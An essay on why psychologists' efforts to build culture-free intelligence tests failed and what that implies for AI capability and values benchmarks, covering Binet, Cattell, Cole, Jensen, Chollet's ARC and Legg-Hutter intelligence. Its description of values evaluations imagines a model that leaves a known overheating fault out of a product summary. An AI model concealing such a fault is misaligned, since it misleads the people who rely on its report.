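# What Failed Attempts at Culture-Free Intelligence Tests Teach About Evaluating AI Capabilities and Values

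## The search for a culture-free test, and what AI evaluations are

A culture-free intelligence test is meant to produce scores that do not depend on anything a culture teaches, such as vocabulary, schoolwork or general knowledge. Psychologists began trying to build such tests in the 1910s, but from about 1950 most of them gave up on removing culture's influence entirely. Companies and research institutes now test what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do and how they tend to behave, and these testers may face some of the same difficulties. To judge whether they do, a reader needs to know what the psychologists tried, what terms they developed, and how AI testing works.

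### Binet's scale

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Parisian schoolchildren who could not keep up. The commission needed a way to identify those who should have special teaching. Earlier attempts to measure intelligence had tested the senses. Francis Galton in England had measured keenness of sight and hearing, but by 1901 American studies had found no relation between such measures and students' grades. Binet and Théodore Simon, a young physician, tested memory, comprehension and judgment instead. According to Minton's (1998) *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals"*, they tried out tasks on children from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept thirty that separated the children thought normal from those thought retarded, in the language of the time. The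 tasks ranged in difficulty from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between two abstract words, such as boredom and weariness.

In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged the scale by age. Minton reports that they placed a task at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it, and a child's "mental level" was the age group whose performance the child matched. The method needs very little theory, because Binet and Simon chose tasks that older children passed and younger ones did not, which they could find out by trying the tasks in a school.

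Michael Cole's *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* describes the tasks in Binet's test as a sample of schoolwork. It says that Binet and his colleagues watched classrooms, looked at textbooks, talked to teachers and then wrote tasks like the ones schools set. (Cole puts the pass mark at half the children of a given age, which is lower than Minton's figure.) Binet (1905), however, said in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* that he wanted the first scale to measure natural intelligence apart from instruction, and that the examiner should treat the child as someone who could neither read nor write: "We give him nothing to read, nothing to write". So the wish for a test that did not depend on schooling was already present when the first successful test was made.

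The 1908 scale fits Cole's description better. At the eight-year level, children read a passage and recalled two facts from it, wrote from dictation, and counted coins. At the ten-year level, they named the months and nine pieces of money. Binet and Simon examined a seven-year-old boy, René T., who scored a year ahead of his age but failed to name the five-franc piece, did not know what year it was, and could not attempt a sentence-making task because he had not learned to write. They attributed his failures on the hardest tasks mainly to lack of instruction. They also expected later testers to be stricter than they were about removing tasks that education influenced.

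### Tests without words

Later testers had a practical reason to seek a culture-free test. By the 1930s psychologists were testing army recruits, job applicants, deaf people and immigrants, many of whom might score low on a verbal test only because they had not learned the language or had missed the schooling. Pilliner, who directed a test research unit at the University of Edinburgh, illustrates the problem with arithmetic in *Testing with Educationally Disadvantaged Children*. A pupil who has been taught badly, or not at all, will do badly on an arithmetic test. The score is a fair measure of what the pupil can do now, but a poor guide to how the pupil would do with a decent teacher. Translating a verbal test does not solve the problem either, since the same questions may be harder or easier in another language. Pilliner understood why testers next tried to drop language altogether.

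The United States Army did so on a large scale in 1917. Robert Yerkes, then president of the American Psychological Association, gathered a group of psychologists to write tests for recruits. Men who could read took a written examination, the Army Alpha. According to the historian of science Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, men who could not read or who failed Alpha took a pictorial test, the Army Beta. In one part of Beta, recruits identified what was missing from each of a series of drawings. The answers to the sample items in Official ASVAB's *Army Alpha* include a mouth, an eye, a nose, a hand and a chimney. Anyone can notice a missing nose, but a man who grew up among houses without chimneys has no reason to notice a missing chimney, so he loses the point. Understanding Race's *Yerkes Intelligence Test* gives the usual modern verdict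 that scores tended to follow years of residence in the United States and familiarity with its dominant culture.

Other testers looked for material less tied to any one country. In the same decade Stanley Porteus, a psychologist in Australia, had people trace a route through printed mazes with a pencil without entering a dead end. Florence Goodenough, an American, published the Draw-a-Man test in 1926. The child drew a man, and the examiner gave points for the parts and proportions included, not for artistic merit. In Britain John Raven, working at first with the geneticist Lionel Penrose, developed the Progressive Matrices between 1936 and 1938. Test-takers saw a geometric pattern with a piece missing and chose the piece that completed it from six or eight options by working out the rules behind the pattern. The sixty puzzles were arranged in order of increasing difficulty. The test needed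 no reading and was simple to score, and from 1942 every entrant to the British armed forces took a twenty-minute version.

Raymond Cattell, a British psychologist working in the United States, made the boldest claim when he called the test he published in 1940 "culture-free". It had seven sets of non-verbal puzzles, and test-takers learned what to do in each from worked examples instead of spoken instructions. Cattell hoped this design would measure general intelligence regardless of a person's social position, command of language or upbringing.

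In a 1941 study that Brown (2016) describes in *Hebb and Cattell*, Cattell and his colleagues gave four tests, including his own, to American-born and immigrant children and ranked the tests by how free of culture they seemed. Cattell's test came second, behind a performance test by Grace Arthur and ahead of a revised version of Binet's scale and an arithmetic test. The result is slightly awkward for a test called "culture-free", both because another test ranked higher and because ranking tests this way treats freedom from culture as a matter of degree.

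### From "free" to "fair" to "reduced"

Goodenough changed her mind about culture-free tests in a 1950 review, written with Dale Harris, of two decades of research on children's drawings. By then, testers had used Draw-a-Man with many cultural and ethnic groups. Pilliner reports that the review called the hope of a culture-free test, for whatever attribute, "illusory", so its conclusion applies to more than intelligence.

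The names of the tests came to claim less as well. A 1949 handbook still called Cattell's test "Culture Free", but by 1965 reviewers knew it as "Culture Fair". Makers of culture-fair tests describe them as using only material that is equally familiar to all the groups they compare. This is a weaker claim than freedom from culture, since the material can come from a culture as long as the groups share it. The label "culture-reduced" is weaker still and means only that a test depends less on cultural learning than other tests do.

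Testers changed their approach because of the evidence. The norms for Cattell's test held roughly in societies similar to the one where he had developed it, but average scores were often much lower in less similar ones. In African countries, people with more education did better on non-verbal tests. The Davis-Eells Games, which American researchers designed to reduce social-class bias, still showed class differences. The most striking case in Pilliner's survey comes from Israel, where Gina Ortar gave over a thousand children both the verbal and the non-verbal halves of a standard intelligence test. The children fell into five groups by background, from recent immigrants of Middle Eastern origin to a high-status group born in Israel. After re-standardising both halves for Israeli children, Ortar found larger gaps between the groups on the non-verbal half. The non-verbal half was therefore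 more affected by culture, or at least by something that separated these groups.

Some attempts partly succeeded. The British sociologist Basil Bernstein found a smaller gap between middle-class and working-class children on Raven's matrices than on verbal reasoning tests, as one would hope from a culture-reduced test used within one country. Pilliner, writing in 1967 or later, was unimpressed on the whole, and advised anyone still looking for a test equally fair to every culture to remember the alchemists' search for the philosopher's stone.

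### The vocabulary of testing

An *item* is a single question or task in a test. A *construct* is the unobserved quality that the tester wants to measure with the items, such as intelligence or honesty. For example, Binet and Simon could not observe René T.'s intelligence directly, but they watched him count on his fingers to make change from twenty sous and inferred something about it.

A count of correct answers means little until it is compared with other people's results. The people used for that comparison are the *norm group*. Binet and Simon checked their scale on 203 children in Paris schools, of whom 103 performed at the level of their age, 44 above it and 56 below. They stressed that these children came from the working class. A "mental level of eight" therefore meant performance like that of an eight-year-old in those schools. The results did not show whether it meant anything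 about a child in Brussels or Dakar.

*Reliability* is the degree to which the same people would get the same results if tested again. René repeated a string of five digits correctly on one attempt out of three, which was a pass under the rules, but on another day he might well have failed. Children's attention wanders, and Binet and Simon thought it absurd to judge a child on any single task. Adding up many items partly cancels out these chance variations. *Validity* is how far evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. A test can be reliable and still support a bad interpretation. If René could never name the five-franc piece when shown it, that would be good evidence that he didn't know the coin, but poor evidence about his intelligence, particularly if he had never held one.

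The *general factor* comes from Charles Spearman, an English psychologist who noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained the pattern with a single quantity, *g*, that contributes to every test. In its simplest form the model is

x_i = a_i · g + s_i

where x_i is a person's score on test i (measured from the average), a_i is how strongly that test depends on *g*, and s_i is whatever is particular to that test, including chance. Cattell was after a measure of *g* without the schooling. The correlations themselves are a solid finding, though they do not settle whether *g* is one thing in the head or a convenient summary of several.

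In 1943 Cattell divided general ability in two. *Fluid* intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by seeing how things are related. In his account it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. *Crystallized* intelligence consists of skills and habits of judgment that people developed using fluid intelligence but no longer need it to exercise. Cattell compared it to "a dead coral formation" in a letter to Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who studied patients after brain surgery. One of Hebb's patients, who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests and below average on most of the others, so a person could clearly be strong in one ability and weak in the other. Hebb had presented a very similar division in 1941 under the names A and B, and Brown argues from their correspondence that Cattell adopted Hebb's idea and renamed it. Cattell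 acknowledged in print that Hebb had stated two-thirds of the theory independently. The distinction gave researchers seeking a culture-free test a clearer goal, to measure fluid intelligence alone.

One more piece of notation is useful. In their 1941 study Cattell and his colleagues wrote a person's performance on an intelligence test as a sum:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

Here G is the inherited part of general ability, and dG is the part that environment adds or takes away. The term c stands for how close the person's upbringing is to the culture in which the tester framed the test, and t for familiarity with tests and test situations. The term f stands for passing fluctuations in ability, fv for passing fluctuations in effort or interest, e for chance error and K for special abilities. The *familiarity effect*, the part of a score due to earlier contact with a test's content,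 format or conventions, is roughly c plus t. A tester observes only P, so to find out how much of it is c and t, the tester has to vary the test or the people and see what changes.

### What AI evaluations are

The AI models discussed here are large neural networks. Companies train them on enormous quantities of text, code and images, and then train them further to follow instructions. Developers do not program the resulting skills and tendencies individually, so they discover them largely by testing. Much of this testing uses a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows people to compare models. A model receives each task through a *harness*, the software that presents the test, lets the model keep notes or use tools, and collects its answers.

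A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. In a typical item on abstract reasoning, the evaluator shows the model three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by colouring every enclosed area yellow. The evaluator then shows the model a new grid and asks it to produce the matching one, and the answer counts only if every square is right. The format resembles that of Raven's matrices. Other items ask the model to fix a faulty computer program or prove a theorem. A right answer is fairly strong evidence that the model can solve the item under those conditions, provided it has not seen the answer before. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the ability or the software running the test may have garbled the grid.

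A *values evaluation* tests what a model prefers, endorses or tends to do when it has several options. Suppose the evaluator tells the model that it works for a maker of electric heaters and asks for an upbeat product summary to send to a shop. One of the attached files is a laboratory note about a heater that overheated. The model can mention the fault in the summary, raise it with the manager first, or leave it out, and the evaluator records which it does. Some values evaluations are simpler and resemble opinion surveys, in which the model rates statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Neither kind has a correct answer in the way the grid puzzle does. Someone has to decide which conduct counts as honest, and whether a model's conduct in an invented office is good evidence of how it would act in a real one.

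The psychologists' terms apply fairly well to AI evaluations. The construct may be reasoning or honesty. Reliability matters because a model often gives different answers to the same item on different runs. The norm group is usually a set of other models, and sometimes a group of human volunteers. Three of the psychologists' mistakes may also apply, though this is less obvious.

Hidden familiarity with test items can affect scores. The recruit who had never seen a chimney lost a point that a recruit from Ohio gained, because of a difference in familiarity rather than intelligence. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is *contamination*, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data. Contamination may be easier to check for, since a company can at least search the text it trained a model on, while nobody can list everything a recruit saw as a child.

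Another possible cause of the failure is that people disagree about what intelligence is. Binet and Simon could choose items that separated older from younger children without settling that question, and a benchmark's makers can likewise keep the items that separate strong models from weak ones without settling what reasoning is. For a narrow purpose this may do no harm. The Paris commission wanted to know which children needed special teaching, and a software company may only want to know whether a model can repair its programs. The difficulty starts when people call the same score a measure of intelligence or reasoning.

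The last is applying a conclusion about one population to another, as testers did when they used Cattell's norms in societies unlike the one that had produced them. People do something similar when they give a model an exam written for humans and interpret the score as they would a student's. The problem looks worse for AI, because any two groups of people have far more in common with each other than either has with a language model. But a company can often test a model on the job it has in mind, and then it has less need to infer anything from anyone else's scores.

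## Whether any test can be free of culture

Cattell had an argument for calling his 1940 test "culture-free", and it was better than the test's later history might suggest. It has three premises:

- Some experience is common to all human beings.
- A tester can build items out of that experience and nothing else.
- When everyone is equally familiar with the material, the remaining differences in score reflect ability.

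If all of these hold, a culture-free test is possible. If any of them fails, a tester may still be able to build a test that depends less on culture than other tests do, but that is a different claim and needs its own defence.

Cattell listed things he believed people everywhere knew. According to Kostrzewski (1997), in *Testy inteligencji "culture-fair"*, the list included the human body and its parts, footprints, the sun, moon and stars, clouds, lightning, fire, smoke, water, parents, children, simple family relations, and trees and animals in outline and not by species. Cattell made an exception for the Inuit, who might not know trees. He also had some support from studies in the early 1930s, which had found that puzzles about relations between simple shapes depended strongly on Spearman's *g*. One of the researchers, William Stephenson, thought such puzzles depended less than any others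 on a person's experience of life.

### What people everywhere share

It is hard to deny that some experience is common to everyone. Even Michael Cole, who thinks a culture-free test is absurd, accepts something close to this. In *Mind as a Cultural Achievement* (1981), he wrote that newborns everywhere share an evolutionary inheritance and a readiness to learn. He objects to culture-free tests because he thinks that experience shapes all the higher mental processes, such as reasoning, and that each culture organises experience in its own way.

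Cole's later essay, *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing*, ends with a remark by the anthropologist Franz Boas that "mind, independent of experience, is inconceivable". This is probably true, but it doesn't refute Cattell, who needed only experiences that people everywhere share, such as seeing water run downhill.

Some evidence suggests that culture hardly affects certain tests. Around 1900 the English researcher W. H. R. Rivers tested people in the Torres Strait, north of Australia, on simple tasks such as spotting a gap in a line and recognising colours. Individuals differed, but Rivers found no impressive differences between the islanders and English people. This does not help Cattell's case, because these are sensory tasks like Galton's, which had already failed as measures of intelligence.

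Anastasi made a broader version of this complaint in the mid-1980s, in *Some Emerging Trends in Psychological Measurement*. She argued that a test limited to what many cultures have in common is likely to have little to do with what it should predict. The tests that psychologists had called culture-free relied heavily on spatial and perceptual skills, and they predicted success at school and work less well than ordinary intelligence tests did.

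### From shared things to shared pictures

Even a test item about something everyone knows, such as the sun, has to use a drawing, and some people are unfamiliar with drawings. Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, describes how Me'en people in Ethiopia responded when researchers gave them pictures on paper. They ignored the pictures and examined the paper, sniffing it, crumpling it to hear the noise, and chewing bits of it. Yet the same people could recognise pictures printed on coarse cloth.

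That case is extreme, and a test on cloth might have solved the problem, but other difficulties are harder to fix. When a researcher asked Waodani adults in Ecuador to copy a pattern with coloured blocks, they chose the colours arbitrarily, often rotated the design, and made lopsided designs symmetrical. Many said the result was "the same" as the original. An examiner who counts colour and orientation would mark these copies wrong, but the Waodani may have had a different idea of which features mattered. Gonthier points out that interpreters can translate a verbal test into the local language, but the pictures in a visual test are left as they are.

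In his own test, Cattell used outlines of leaves, animals, people and stars, which were on his list, but Kostrzewski reports that most of the drawings were geometric figures such as lines, circles, squares and triangles. Squares and triangles are not on the list. They are common in places with rulers, printed paper and tiled floors, and Cattell seems to have assumed that they were common everywhere.

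Practice can reduce this sort of unfamiliarity. The Me'en learned to recognise pictures on paper after gradual practice, and Cattell put 32 introductory items before the 100 in the main part of his test. But a tester who provides practice is no longer relying on experience that everyone already has, and is instead trying to give everyone enough of it before the test begins. How much practice is enough probably depends on the group, and a fixed set of worked examples cannot allow for that.

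### From equal familiarity to ability

Even if a tester found material that everyone knew equally well, scores might still depend on what people were used to doing with it. Anastasi describes it as well established that cultures differ in how closely they tie a skill to the setting where people use it. A child who learns by helping adults learns each skill in that setting. A child at school works at a desk on problems from many parts of life, and gets used to looking for what they have in common. In societies without writing, people with a good deal of Western-style schooling were more likely to answer in terms of broad concepts than people of the same age with a traditional upbringing.

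Two people could recognise every picture in a puzzle and still score differently because one of them has spent years at school looking for general rules. If schooling only teaches people what testers want, the difference reflects familiarity with tests. If schooling makes people better at reasoning, the difference reflects ability, but then ability depends partly on culture, and a good test of it could not be culture-free.

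In 1971 Cattell defined a culture-fair test as one based on material and habits common to all cultures. He added that such a test need not remove differences between races or classes if those differences were real. This is logically sound, because a perfectly fair test could still show a gap between groups. But it also means that comparing average scores alone cannot show whether a test is fair.

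### A West African Binet

Cole's best-known argument against culture-free tests is a thought experiment in *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing*. He imagines that a West African Binet created the first intelligence test while living among the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in the interior of Liberia with whom Cole had worked. Like the French Binet, this one wants to find the children who need extra teaching.

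He cannot test everything a Kpelle adult has to know, any more than Binet could test everything a Parisian had to know. Binet dealt with this by sampling schoolwork. The nearest Kpelle equivalent of a school is the "bush school", where children live apart from their villages for three or four years under the direction of elders. The elders keep some of the teaching secret on pain of death, but outsiders know that the children learn to farm, build houses, track animals and shoot birds, and learn the group's lore through ceremonies, stories, myths and riddles.

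Like the French Binet, the West African Binet wants tasks that distinguish between children. He therefore excludes everyday vocabulary, as well as cutting brush and sowing rice, which every child can do before going to bush school. Good candidates would be building a house, naming the leaves that go into medicines, knowing the group's laws and history, and interpreting riddles. He could add tests for future weavers, blacksmiths, midwives and bonesetters. Some of this testing would be easy to arrange, since Kpelle children already play games that involve naming leaves and remembering riddles.

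A Kpelle acquaintance of Cole's used the word "clever" for skill in dealing with other people, not for things like farming. Cole illustrates this kind of cleverness with a case from the anthropologist Beryl Bellman. An elder in a secret society told a long story about how he had become a high-ranking shaman, and then told a riddle, also in the form of a story. The riddle had the same structure as the autobiography, though the two seemed unrelated to an outsider. Listeners who had to agree with the riddle therefore also had to agree, at least in part, with the elder's claim to be above his fellow shamans.

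The West African Binet should be sampling exactly this sort of behaviour, but he can't write fifty items like it. The elder made up the "item" himself, and it worked only because of what these particular listeners knew about him. No tester can produce a room full of rival shamans on demand, the way a teacher can produce a multiplication problem.

Cole then imagines giving the easier parts of the Kpelle test to American children, who would do terribly. More than one American with a doctorate has failed to learn the leaf names. The children's parents would object that the test was biased and demand one free of Kpelle culture, so Cole asks what the West African Binet might offer them. He would not offer a puzzle made of exact geometric figures, because the Kpelle had no writing, drew little and had no means of drawing straight lines. He would not ask children to memorise a list of words or nonsense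 syllables either, since Kpelle adults do nothing of the kind. He might ask them to recall the names of their relatives, but the Kpelle teach their children genealogies, and few American children could name their father's mother's father. Cole concludes that the West African Binet would probably use none of the subtests that Western psychologists have called culture-free. Each Binet would choose activities that his own society values and that distinguish people within it, and the two societies value different activities.

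The example of relatives is the most damaging to Cattell's argument because people can share an experience without being equally good at the tasks a tester builds from it. Cattell rightly listed parents, children and family relations among the things known to everyone, but the Kpelle, unlike Americans, practise reciting them.

The thought experiment proves less than Cole claims. It shows that people who follow Binet's method in different societies should expect to get different tests. Cattell, however, would have accepted puzzles that no society had any use for, as long as people everywhere could understand them, because he wasn't trying to sample what his society valued, as Binet was. A puzzle invented in one society may also work well in another. A Kpelle Binet would never have invented Raven's matrices, but a Kpelle teenager might still solve them well after some practice with drawings.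 Cole's thought experiment can't settle whether that would happen, because the question requires experiments with real people.

### Jensen's continuum

Arthur Jensen, an American educational psychologist, accepted that no test is perfectly free of culture but denied that this mattered much. A blog post by menghu, *Educability and Group Differences Jensen 1973*, reprints passages from the 1973 book in which he set out his view. Jensen thought that tests lie on a continuum of cultural loading. He put Raven's matrices near the low end and the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test near the high end. In the Peabody test, the examiner says a word and the child points to one of four pictures. The later items use rarer words, such as "caboose", "kayak" and "hassock".

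In Jensen's account, a test is culturally loaded to the extent that its difficulty comes from the rarity of its content. Fewer Americans can say what the Koran is than what the Bible is, but neither question takes much thought. An item can also be harder because it requires more thought about common content. Almost every child knows what colour a fire engine is. Working out how long a fire engine needs to travel five miles at fifty miles an hour is harder, although that question contains little that is rarer.

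Even if no test is free of culture, it doesn't follow that all tests are equally cultural. Calling one test "less loaded" than another can still have a definite meaning, just as engineers can say which of two bearings has less friction although no bearing is free of it.

What counts as rare depends on who is taking the test, however. Jensen measured the rarity of the Peabody words by how often they appeared in American books, magazines and newspapers. For a Kpelle child, the names of medicinal leaves are common and patterns of straight lines are rare, so the order of the tests might change. Something like this happened in Gina Ortar's Israeli study, where the non-verbal half of the test produced larger gaps between groups than the verbal half. Each set of groups that a tester wants to compare may have its own continuum.

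Researchers also disagree about whether complexity can be separated from cultural loading. Jensen wrote that the most complex items use the most common content. Gonthier, citing later work, says that the tests most dependent on *g* are more complex, more heritable and more culturally loaded. The two claims are hard to reconcile as general rules unless Jensen and Gonthier mean different things by cultural loading, which they may.

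The weakest part of Jensen's account is the far end of the continuum. He treated a perfectly culture-free test as one with a heritability of 1, meaning that genetic differences account for all the differences in score within a population. But heritability also rises when people's upbringings become more alike. If every school in a country taught the same poem in the same way, most of the remaining differences in how well people recited it might be genetic. Nobody abroad would know a line of it. High heritability within one group is therefore no sign that a test is free of that group's culture. (Jensen went on to use the contrast between Raven's matrices and the Peabody test to argue for genetic differences between races. That argument is heavily disputed, and the idea of a continuum does not depend on it.)

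### Chollet's list of assumptions

AI researchers have run into the same problem when comparing machines with people. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that every test of intelligence involves prior knowledge, so testers should write down what that knowledge is instead of trying to eliminate it. Chollet worried that developers can get a high score on almost any task by building in knowledge of the task or by training a system on unlimited examples. A chess program, for example, may play brilliantly but be unable to learn anything else. A score therefore means little unless the tester knows what the system started with.

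Part of Chollet's reasoning comes from the "no free lunch" theorem in learning theory, according to which no method of learning is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A learner does well on some problems because its assumptions happen to suit them. If he is right to apply this to minds, a test that required no prior knowledge would be impossible to pass, since nobody could work out a rule from three examples without some idea of what rules are like.

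Chollet recommended that a test's makers describe all the knowledge it assumes and, for comparisons between people and machines, limit this to Core Knowledge. He complained that ordinary intelligence tests make many assumptions about what people know and never state them. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a set of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles of the type described earlier, and he listed what they assume:

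- *Objects.* Coloured squares that touch, or that have the same colour, can form a single thing. It continues to exist when something covers it, and it can affect other things by contact.
- *Goals.* A change from one grid to the next can look like the work of someone trying to achieve something. Chollet thought this was useful but perhaps not necessary.
- *Number.* Test-takers can count, compare, sort, add and subtract quantities up to about ten.
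- *Geometry.* They understand lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, changes of size, and being inside or outside something.

The puzzles contain no words, no pictures of cats or dogs, and no learned symbols, not even arrows.

The idea is not entirely new, since Cattell also had a list. But Cattell's list named the sun and the moon and left out the triangles that his test used, while Chollet's list describes the abilities that his puzzles use. Anyone who doubts that everyone has one of these abilities can look for the puzzles that rely on it and try them on people who may lack it.

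Listing the knowledge a test assumes doesn't guarantee that test-takers have exactly that knowledge, though. Chollet himself ruled out using such a test to compare people with a system that has more prior knowledge than the test assumes. A system with less should count as disadvantaged. Taken strictly, this rule would exclude most of today's large models, which have learned far more than Core Knowledge from their training data.

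*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the ARC tests, calls the design "culture-fair" and says that it lets people and machines compete on an equal footing. Its reason is that the puzzles rely on a few innate abilities and avoid knowledge from language, mathematics or culture. Cattell believed something very similar about his own test. Chollet was more careful. He listed among ARC's weaknesses that scientists do not yet know exactly what knowledge is innate, and that the puzzles may not capture it correctly. He showed that people could solve the puzzles by giving them to three people with high IQs, at least one of whom solved each puzzle. That result doesn't show whether people who grew up without grids could solve them.

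### How universal Core Knowledge is

Chollet took the theory from the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who set it out in *Core Knowledge* (2007). They argued that people have separate systems for dealing with objects, agents, number and space, and suggested there might be a fifth for telling members of one's own group from outsiders. Much of their evidence comes from infants. Babies a few months old tend to look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, which psychologists usually interpret as surprise. Some critics think the babies are only reacting to an unusual sight. The theory also draws on evidence from animals, such as newly hatched chicks, which have some of the same abilities without being taught.

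For a culture-fair test, the more useful evidence comes from adults and older children in societies with little schooling. Stanislas Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues studied the Munduruku, an Amazonian people, in *Core Knowledge of Geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2006). They showed each person sets of six pictures, five of which shared a geometric property that the sixth lacked, such as parallel lines, and asked the person to point to the odd one out. Guessing would give one right answer in six, but the Munduruku got about two-thirds right, roughly the same as American children. The Munduruku also used a simple map to find an object hidden under one of three containers, and succeeded about seven times in ten.

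These are impressive results for people with little or no schooling, few words for geometry and no experience of maps. They also count against the idea that abstract pictures must baffle anyone who did not grow up with them. But American adults did better than the Munduruku on the pictures, so education or something that goes with it still made a difference. The Munduruku also did poorly on one kind of set, which required noticing how one shape had turned into another, for instance by reflection. ARC puzzles consist entirely of changes from one picture to another, and many involve reflection or rotation.

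Number raises a similar doubt. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2004), Pierre Pica, Dehaene and colleagues found that the Munduruku, who have no words for numbers above five, could approximately compare and add large quantities of dots but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. Spelke and Kinzler likewise describe the core number system as imprecise. An ARC puzzle that depends on telling seven squares from eight therefore seems to require counting, which children learn from other people.

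This evidence doesn't show that Core Knowledge is innate, because the Munduruku all had years to learn about space. It may not need to be innate for Chollet's purpose, since people can share knowledge that they all learned early. The evidence supports a fairly large common core, and a better one than Cattell's. It also suggests that ARC goes somewhat beyond that core, so "culture-reduced" would be a safer label than "culture-fair".

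### A scale for every possible agent

Some researchers have tried to avoid human knowledge altogether and define intelligence mathematically. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), proposed a score for any agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. They imagined placing the agent in every environment that a computer program could simulate and adding up how well it did:

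Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, which measures the environment's complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. An agent scores well by collecting high rewards in many environments, especially simple ones.

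This test includes everything, so its items are not drawn from any one place, such as Paris or Liberia. But each item's weight in the score depends on the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the computer that runs it. Mathematicians therefore have to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer able to run any program. If the machine has a built-in command for chess, the shortest program for a chess game may be only a few bits long. Otherwise the program has to spell out the rules, which makes chess count as more complicated and changes its weight.

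The choice of machine has a limited effect, because a programmer can write an interpreter that lets one machine run any program written for another. The lengths of the shortest programs for an environment on two machines therefore never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, c, which is the same for every environment. This difference hardly matters for a program of a million bits. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives most of the weight to short programs, and a difference of c bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^c. If c is only 100, that factor is about 10^30.

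In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable rule of action, even "always press the left-hand button", there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the highest score any agent can get. They also considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine. For an AIXI designed for one machine, there is another machine on which it scores almost 0 although the best agent scores almost 1.

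The proof relies on an environment that behaves normally until an agent presses anything other than the left-hand button, after which it never gives another reward. On a reference machine chosen so that this environment has a very short program, the environment gets nearly all the weight, and always pressing left is close to the best any agent can do.

Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. That is correct if it means that the formula cannot rank agents until someone chooses a reference machine, but it does not follow that every choice is equally reasonable. The machines in the proof are contrived, and no ordinary programming language has a short command for punishing a wrong action. But there is no generally accepted definition of a natural reference machine that would rule them out. The position is a little like Jensen's, in that some choices look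 much less peculiar than others although none is neutral. AI testers do have an advantage over psychologists, because they can write down the reference machine exactly and all use the same one, which nobody can do with a culture.

Chollet rejected measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He thought a test has to start from some range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He used route-finding to show that people are specialised too. People come close to the best answer when they look for the shortest route through a small number of points on a page, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than someone who just goes to the farthest remaining point each time. Computer programs for the two tasks are about the same length, so the tasks are about equally simple on most reference machines, yet people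 find the longest route harder. A test based on Core Knowledge in effect uses the human mind as its reference machine. This makes sense for comparing machines with people, but the scores would not rank all possible minds.

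## What it means for a test to be biased

Ortar's results in Israel made it natural to suspect non-verbal tests of bias, but psychologists have meant at least three things by that word. Some call a test biased if one group scores lower on average than another. Others call it biased only if people of equal ability get different scores because they belong to different groups. Still others call it biased if people with the same score go on to do better or worse at school or work depending on their group.

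For short, these are the standards of equal averages, equal measurement and equal prediction. Most early evidence against culture-free tests concerned group averages, which are a poor guide to bias. Equal measurement is a better standard but much harder to check. If the groups differ in ability, a test that meets the equal measurement standard will usually fail the equal prediction standard.

### Equal averages

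Allison Davis and Kenneth Eells published the Davis-Eells Games in 1953 to remove social-class differences from intelligence testing. They thought ordinary tests favoured middle-class children by using the words and problems of the classroom. In the Games, a teacher read the questions aloud and children answered by choosing between drawings of everyday situations. Davis, Eells and their colleagues assumed that children from richer and poorer homes hardly differed in inborn ability, so the two groups should get about the same average score if the test worked.

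*A comparison of Davis-Eells and Kuhlmann-Finch scores of children* describes a study in which 194 children from high-status homes and 200 from low-status homes, in three cities, took both the Davis-Eells Games and an ordinary group test. The results did not support the claim that the Games were culturally fairer than other group tests. The researchers also questioned the assumption that the two groups of children were equal to begin with.

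That doubt was reasonable, because average scores alone can't distinguish between two explanations for the gap. The drawings may still have suited middle-class children better, or years of worse food and schooling may have left some of the poorer children less good at solving problems by the time they took the test, whatever their ability at birth.

In the early 1950s Frank McGurk, an American psychologist, compared questions instead of whole tests. He had judges sort questions from existing intelligence tests by how much they seemed to depend on culture, then gave the most and least cultural ones to Black and white high-school students. The gap between the groups was larger on the least cultural questions, the opposite of what we would expect if cultural content caused it. McGurk returned to the subject with Arthur Jensen in 1987. *Factors Related to Mean Score Group Differences on Cognitive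 Ability Tests* (Cuppello, Zibarras and Corr, 2025), a review of 225 papers, lists the 1987 study among those that found no biased questions, or too little bias to affect total scores much.

McGurk's result is strong evidence that testers could not close the gap by removing questions that look cultural. It is weaker evidence that culture has no effect, because the judges could only go by how the questions looked, and a puzzle about triangles can depend on culture without appearing to.

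Robert Williams, a Black American psychologist, made the opposite kind of test. His 1972 Black Intelligence Test of Cultural Homogeneity covered the meanings of 100 words and phrases as Black Americans then used them, such as "alley apple" and "black draught". He gave it to 100 Black and 100 white high-school students in St. Louis, half of them from poor families and half from middle-income ones. The Black students averaged 87 correct answers and the white students 51.

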